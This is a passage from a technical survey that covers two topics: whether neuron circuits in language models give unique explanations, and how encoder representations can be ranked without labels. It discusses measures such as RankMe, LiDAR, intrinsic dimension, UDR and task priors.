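Networks trained on one logic gate may be unusually ambiguous, and two studies from 2026 looked for the same problem in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the model has to get to Simba first and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, such as Simba. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

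Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were usually enough to change the preferred answer, and often two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it. Such pairs existed for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. They were more common when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. The full group therefore matters, but often no part of it is necessary.

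Yavuz found an ambiguity like that of total cholesterol in another experiment. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27% on questions about capital cities. Replacing the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. "Removing" a neuron's contribution can mean either intervention, but only the first result would suggest that these neurons matter to the answer.

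In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared whole circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using an algorithm that deletes connections with little effect on the output. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands shared only 37% of their combined connections. Circuits extracted twice from the same band shared only slightly more, 38.5%.

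The circuits for different bands did mostly the same thing, although their differences had looked like specialisation for rare or common words. Connections found in only one band helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped internal activations between bands, these also proved interchangeable. As a check, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that used different components, and their tests detected the difference.

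These circuits differ in their individual connections but compute the same thing, so they count as many circuits at one level of description and as one mechanism at a coarser level. But some coarser comparisons are misleading. A common shortcut keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including ones the algorithm deleted. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid that different sets of connections were doing the same job. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the pattern did not carry over to a second task.

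### Stricter criteria and looser sameness

One could reply that the criteria behind these results are too weak. Adding a preference for the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in requiring that an explanation cover all of the network's states, that its omissions be justified, and that it pass several kinds of test. These requirements would exclude explanations that meet the current criteria only by ignoring part of the network, but they would still allow two complete descriptions related by an invertible recoding, such as LDL and HDL versus their total and difference.

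Another reply is that uniqueness may not matter. Engineers who want to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions. This reply is reasonable for tested behaviour but riskier for new inputs, where explanations that agreed on the test data may make different predictions.

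Another option is to use a broader definition of equivalence. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method doesn't require a stated explanation. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if the network's own variants are always closer and 1 if they are closer only half the time.

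They tested the method on six hand-built algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the task of working out which person in a sentence received something, pairs of language models averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

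The middle score of 0.43 is the most informative about granularity. The four sorting algorithms count as versions of one explanation if the cut-off is low and as four explanations if it is high. Sun and Toneva accept a similar dependence in their theory. They tie every interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction because defining equivalence without one gave pathological results.

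## Judging a representation without labels or a chosen task

Suppose an engineer has trained forty image encoders and wants to release the best one. The images have no labels, and the engineer doesn't know what users will want to predict. This is common in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data, for instance by giving similar codes to two altered copies of the same photograph. Disentanglement scores need a list of true factors, and Locatello and colleagues found that quantities available during training did not reliably identify the good runs among their VAEs. The engineer could instead measure the geometry of each representation, check whether separate training runs agree, or average performance over many imagined tasks.

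### Effective rank and related measures

A self-supervised encoder can fail by squeezing its codes into a few directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed detecting this with the codes' effective rank. The codes for a set of images form a matrix with one row per image, and its singular values σₖ measure how far the codes spread along perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their total gives a share pₖ, and

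RankMe = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

If four directions have shares of 0.25 each, the exponent is log 4 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the exponent is 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.6.

Linear probes motivate the use of effective rank. A probe's outputs can't vary in more independent directions than its input does, apart from a constant, so a collapsed representation limits what the probe can predict. Garrido and colleagues tested effective rank on 110 models from five training methods, using 11 datasets. Choosing training settings by effective rank instead of by labels lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. But high rank did not guarantee good performance, and they advise comparing only runs of the same method. They also assume that later images overlap in content with the training images.

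The theory concerns ordinary rank, which counts the directions in use, while effective rank also depends on how evenly the codes use them. In the second example, dividing the codes by seven along the first direction makes all four shares equal and raises the effective rank from 2.6 to 4. A linear probe with no limit on its weights can still make the same predictions by multiplying the corresponding weight by seven. The rescaling may still help a probe that penalises large weights or trains only briefly. More generally, *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that a linear map can change the singular values arbitrarily and that even a random network can have a high effective rank.

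Their own measure, LiDAR, treats every image as a separate class and makes several altered copies of it. It then compares the variation between images, Σ_b, with the variation among copies of one image, Σ_w, by taking the effective rank of

Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

but with eigenvalues in place of singular values. Rescaling a direction changes both kinds of variation equally, so it barely affects the result. The choice of alterations does affect it. If the copies differ in colour, LiDAR treats variation in colour as noise, which is reasonable for recognising objects but not for sorting fabrics.

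Thilak and colleagues measured how well each score's ranking of models matched the ranking by probe accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For one training method, I-JEPA, agreement was 0.82 for LiDAR and 0.58 for RankMe when they varied the settings systematically. When they chose the settings at random, it was 0.84 for LiDAR and 0.83 for RankMe. LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy, especially for another method, VICReg, when the embeddings had many dimensions.

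A third measure, α-ReQ, is based on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. The curve λᵢ ∝ i^(−α) is fitted to the sorted variances, and a value of α near 1 is taken as a sign of a good representation. When α is exactly 1, the second direction has 1/2 the variance of the first, and the third direction has 1/3. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) reports that values near 1 were associated with better performance across several architectures and training objectives.

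### A comparison of 260 vision models

In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (August 2026), Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen tested seven such measures, including RankMe and α-ReQ but not LiDAR, on 260 vision models. They trained a linear classifier on each model's final representation for each of six datasets and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the classifiers' test accuracy.

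The most reliable measure overall was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a code on the possibly curved surface where the codes lie. Researchers estimate it from each code's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Lower intrinsic dimension and higher effective rank were both associated with higher accuracy. These results can both hold because a curve has an intrinsic dimension of one but can bend through many directions, as the circle of hues bends through two.

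The table gives the correlations. The last two columns show the lowest and highest values when the researchers analyzed four architecture families separately.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension, all models | RankMe, all models | RankMe, within families | RankMe per coordinate, within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 to 0.90 | −0.54 to 0.27 |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.75 | −0.13 to 0.15 |
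| Food-101 (dishes) | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.63 to 0.87 | −0.48 to 0.24 |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.36 to 0.70 | −0.82 to −0.29 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.65 to 0.94 | −0.30 to 0.39 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.55 to 0.80 | −0.83 to −0.39 |

RankMe looks much better within a family than across all the models, but the last column suggests that it may have been measuring mainly model size, which the engineer already knows. A representation with more coordinates can have a higher effective rank, and larger models in a family often have both more coordinates and better accuracy. After dividing by the number of coordinates, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive. This explanation doesn't apply to the original tests by Garrido and colleagues, in which all the models had the same basic architecture.

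The other measures also depended on the kind of model. A measure that detects clustering of the codes had correlations between −0.63 and −0.91 for self-supervised models on five of the datasets, but no significant correlations for supervised models. Intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation for the ResNet family on four datasets. Arputharaj and colleagues found α-ReQ unstable because α depends on which part of the curve one fits. Where α was below 1, values closer to 1 were associated with lower accuracy on three datasets, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

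These tests compare finished models, whereas Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, followed single training runs on synthetic images with three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. In nine of ten runs, a linear probe's ability to recover the factors rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. During the decline, the training loss kept falling and effective rank, which measures how evenly the codes spread, kept rising. Of 11 label-free signals, eight were better in the declining runs than in runs that had not declined. Using the loss or RankMe to decide when to stop would have meant stopping too late in every declining run, which would have lowered the probe's R² by a median of 0.21. The encoders were small and the images came from one generator, so it is unclear how common such declines are.

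These geometric measures all give the same result for a dot's x and y as for the rotated u and v, because rotating the codes doesn't change any singular value or distance.

### Trusting what separate runs have in common

Comparing coordinates across training runs can detect a rotation. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* proposes Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) for VAEs. UDR assumes that disentangled models of the same data are alike, while entangled models are entangled in different ways. This assumption relies on Rolínek and colleagues' explanation of why VAEs tend to settle on particular axes.

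The method trains many copies with different seeds and compares them in pairs. For each pair it makes a table R, where Rₐᵦ is the strength of the relation between coordinate a of one model and coordinate b of the other, ignoring sign. It leaves out coordinates that carry almost no information. If the models have m and n informative coordinates, the score is

[Σᵦ (maxₐ Rₐᵦ)² / Σₐ Rₐᵦ + Σₐ (maxᵦ Rₐᵦ)² / Σᵦ Rₐᵦ] / (m + n)

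A model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

If two runs both store a dot's position as x and y, each coordinate has one perfect match and the score is 1. If one run stores x and y and the other stores u and v, every entry in the table is 0.71. Each of the four terms is then 0.5/1.41 = 0.35, and so is the score. But if both runs store u and v, the score is 1 again.

The researchers tested UDR on 5,400 models: six training methods at six strengths, with 50 seeds each, on three datasets. Two of the datasets had adequate labels. On these, UDR's ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with four label-based scores, or 0.60 when it also compared each model with models that had other settings. The label-based scores correlated with one another at only 0.67, so UDR did nearly as well as could be expected. It worked reasonably well with as few as five comparisons per model. UDR's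 scores also had a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of classifiers trained on the representations, compared with 0.72 for the label-based scores.

UDR doesn't require a preferred list of factors. If every run represents colour as hue, saturation and brightness, the models can score well even if the dataset's labels use red, green and blue. However, a good run among bad ones gets a low score because the others don't match it. UDR also doesn't penalise runs for leaving out the same factors, and often scores them higher than complete runs. This fits what Estermann and colleagues found when they selected models for agreement.

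Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, compare how runs develop during training rather than comparing their final coordinates. They record the decoder's activity on a fixed set of images after each pass through the data, and prefer the settings for which different seeds develop most similarly. On images of flat shapes, the rankings based on 25 seeds had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with three label-based scores.

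Both methods fail if the runs share a bias, as when principal component analysis returns the same diagonals every time for a dot whose x and y are correlated. Among the networks trained in Kakati's experiment, almost every one that declined lost the same combination of shape and energy. The training method seems to be the cause, because ten runs of a masked autoencoder on the same images showed no decline, and neither did runs in which the two training copies had only partly matching shapes. Kakati did not apply UDR to these encoders, but a test of agreement would miss a defect that the runs share. As with SAE features that return for every seed, agreement rules out some accidents of training but not errors built into the method.

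Agreement between coordinates may also be the wrong criterion for the engineer. Comparing two encoders that differ only by a rotation gives a low UDR score, even though a linear probe can recover the same information from both. UDR is more useful to people who want to interpret or control individual coordinates than to people who want good predictions.

### Averaging over imagined tasks

An engineer who cares mainly about prediction can estimate an encoder's average performance over all the tasks that users might have. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, show how to calculate this without training any probes. For classification, they describe a task by a table G, where Gᵢⱼ is 1 if images i and j have the same label and 0 otherwise. An encoder gives a second table M, which contains the similarity between its codes for each pair of images, shifted so that the entries add up to zero.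 The encoder suits the task if images with the same label have similar codes, so its score is the sum of MᵢⱼGᵢⱼ over all pairs. They justify this score by proving that the smallest squared error of a linear probe depends on the labels only through which images share one.

They then need a distribution over tasks, which they call a task prior. They take a table of similarities K from a reference model and give each task a probability proportional to

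exp(Σᵢⱼ GᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / T)

Tasks that group images the reference model considers similar are therefore more probable, and the temperature T controls how much more. Under this distribution, images i and j share a label with probability s(Kᵢⱼ/T), where s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), independently of every other pair. The encoder's average score is

Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ s(Kᵢⱼ/T)

and a similar sum gives the variance. The independence is a simplification, because it allows image 1 to share a label with 2, and 2 with 3, while 1 and 3 have different labels. The researchers use a separate sampling method when they need consistent sets of labels for training probes.

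An example with four images shows how much the prior matters. The images are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. One encoder keeps only colour, so its similarity is 1 for images of the same colour and −1 otherwise. Another does the same for shape. The table gives the two encoders' average scores at T = 1.

| Similarities that define the prior | Colour encoder | Shape encoder |
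|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3.7 | 0 |
| Shape | 0 | 3.7 |
| Colour plus shape | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Patel and Balestriero suggest combining reference models by adding their tables of similarities, but adding the two tables here produces a tie. Raising the temperature T also leads to a tie. As T grows, every pair of images becomes equally likely to share a label or not, and the average score approaches half the sum of M, which is zero for every encoder. A prior that favours no kind of task therefore can't rank encoders by their average score.

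The researchers used EfficientNet-B5 as a reference model to generate tasks for 33 vision models. Models with higher average accuracy also varied less between tasks, and the averages and variances calculated from the formulas correlated imperfectly with those of trained probes. By the formulas, EfficientNet models ranked highest, ahead of more recent designs. That ranking may partly reflect the choice of reference model, because the researchers also found that a model generally gets a higher average when it is the reference itself. It would be better to try several reference models and see which rankings stay the same.

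### Why a ranking needs assumptions about tasks

The difficulty is more general than the choice of a reference model. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Code A records only the first digit. Code B merges 00 with 10 but keeps the other two states distinct, so it preserves more information on average. The table shows the best possible accuracy with each code on three tasks.

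| Code | Information kept | First digit | Second digit | Whether the digits differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% | 75% |

B is the better choice for someone who cares equally about all three tasks and can use a separate rule for each. A becomes better when the first-digit task has more than 60% of the weight and the other two tasks split the rest equally. The amount of information each code keeps doesn't determine which is better, because the codes keep different distinctions.

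Some comparisons need no such weights. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues note that if one code makes every distinction another makes, and more, its best accuracy is never lower, provided the extra detail carries no penalty. David Blackwell's 1951 theorem extends this to noisy codes. As *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) states it, one source of information is at least as valuable as another for every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second. So if neither encoder's output is a noisier version of the other's, each encoder does better than the other on some task.

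The same argument applies to linear probes with unlimited data. If one coordinate of the first encoder is not a linear function of the second encoder's coordinates, a linear probe can predict that coordinate perfectly from the first encoder but not from the second. If the second encoder also has such a coordinate, neither encoder is better for every task. The argument does not apply to the rotated coordinates u and v, because they are linear functions of x and y.

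Blackwell's ordering also has limited practical use, because it ranks the original image at least as high as any code computed from it. People use encoders because they make information easier to extract, and how much this helps depends on how much labelled data the user has. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that the ranking of representations can change as the amount of data grows, even on one task. For example, raw pixels might be better than an encoder's output with ten million labelled examples but much worse with a hundred.

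One could object that this argument gives too much weight to useless tasks. There are 2^8192 ways to divide 8,192 photographs into two groups, and nobody needs an encoder that is good at the random-looking ones, which are almost all of them. Useful tasks tend to group images that resemble one another in ways people care about, which is why Patel and Balestriero give such groupings more weight. Garrido and colleagues also found that models' effective rank on ImageNet had a correlation above 0.99 with their effective rank on other datasets.

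The reply is a good reason to expect some encoders to be better than others for most ordinary purposes. But it depends on an assumption about tasks that can fail for a particular user. For example, intrinsic dimension was a useful guide for recognising objects and flowers but a weak one for satellite images. An engineer who publishes a ranking should therefore say which kinds of task it is meant to cover.

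### Reporting several properties

Another response is to give up on a single ranking. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, propose reporting four properties for each factor of interest:

- Informativeness is how accurately a small probe can predict the factor.
- Equivariance is how predictably the code changes when the factor does. One test asks a probe to work out the size of a change from the codes before and after it, and another asks it to predict the new code.
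- Invariance is how little the code changes under an alteration such as image compression.
- Disentanglement is how little a probe's error for one factor changes when someone alters another.

These tests were applied to image and speech models. The image factors were average hue, saturation and brightness, which software can calculate and adjust without human labels.

Models with similar performance on ordinary tasks differed considerably. SimCLR, which is trained on copies of images with randomly varied colours, predicted brightness well but hue and saturation poorly. Its disentanglement was also one-sided. Changing the brightness disturbed its predictions of saturation, but changing the saturation had little effect on its predictions of brightness. Model size had no consistent effect, since larger ResNet models were less invariant to compression and larger DINO models were more invariant.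 The speech models that were best for predicting speaking rate tended to have codes that changed less predictably when the researchers sped up or slowed down the recording.

Someone still has to choose the factors, and measuring three properties of colour reveals little about how a model represents shape. A high value is also not always better. Plachouras and colleagues acknowledge that whether invariance is desirable depends on the task. A list of properties lets each user apply their own priorities. Someone sorting fabrics by shade can rule out an encoder that has discarded hue, but someone who needs to recognise the same chair under different lamps may prefer that encoder.
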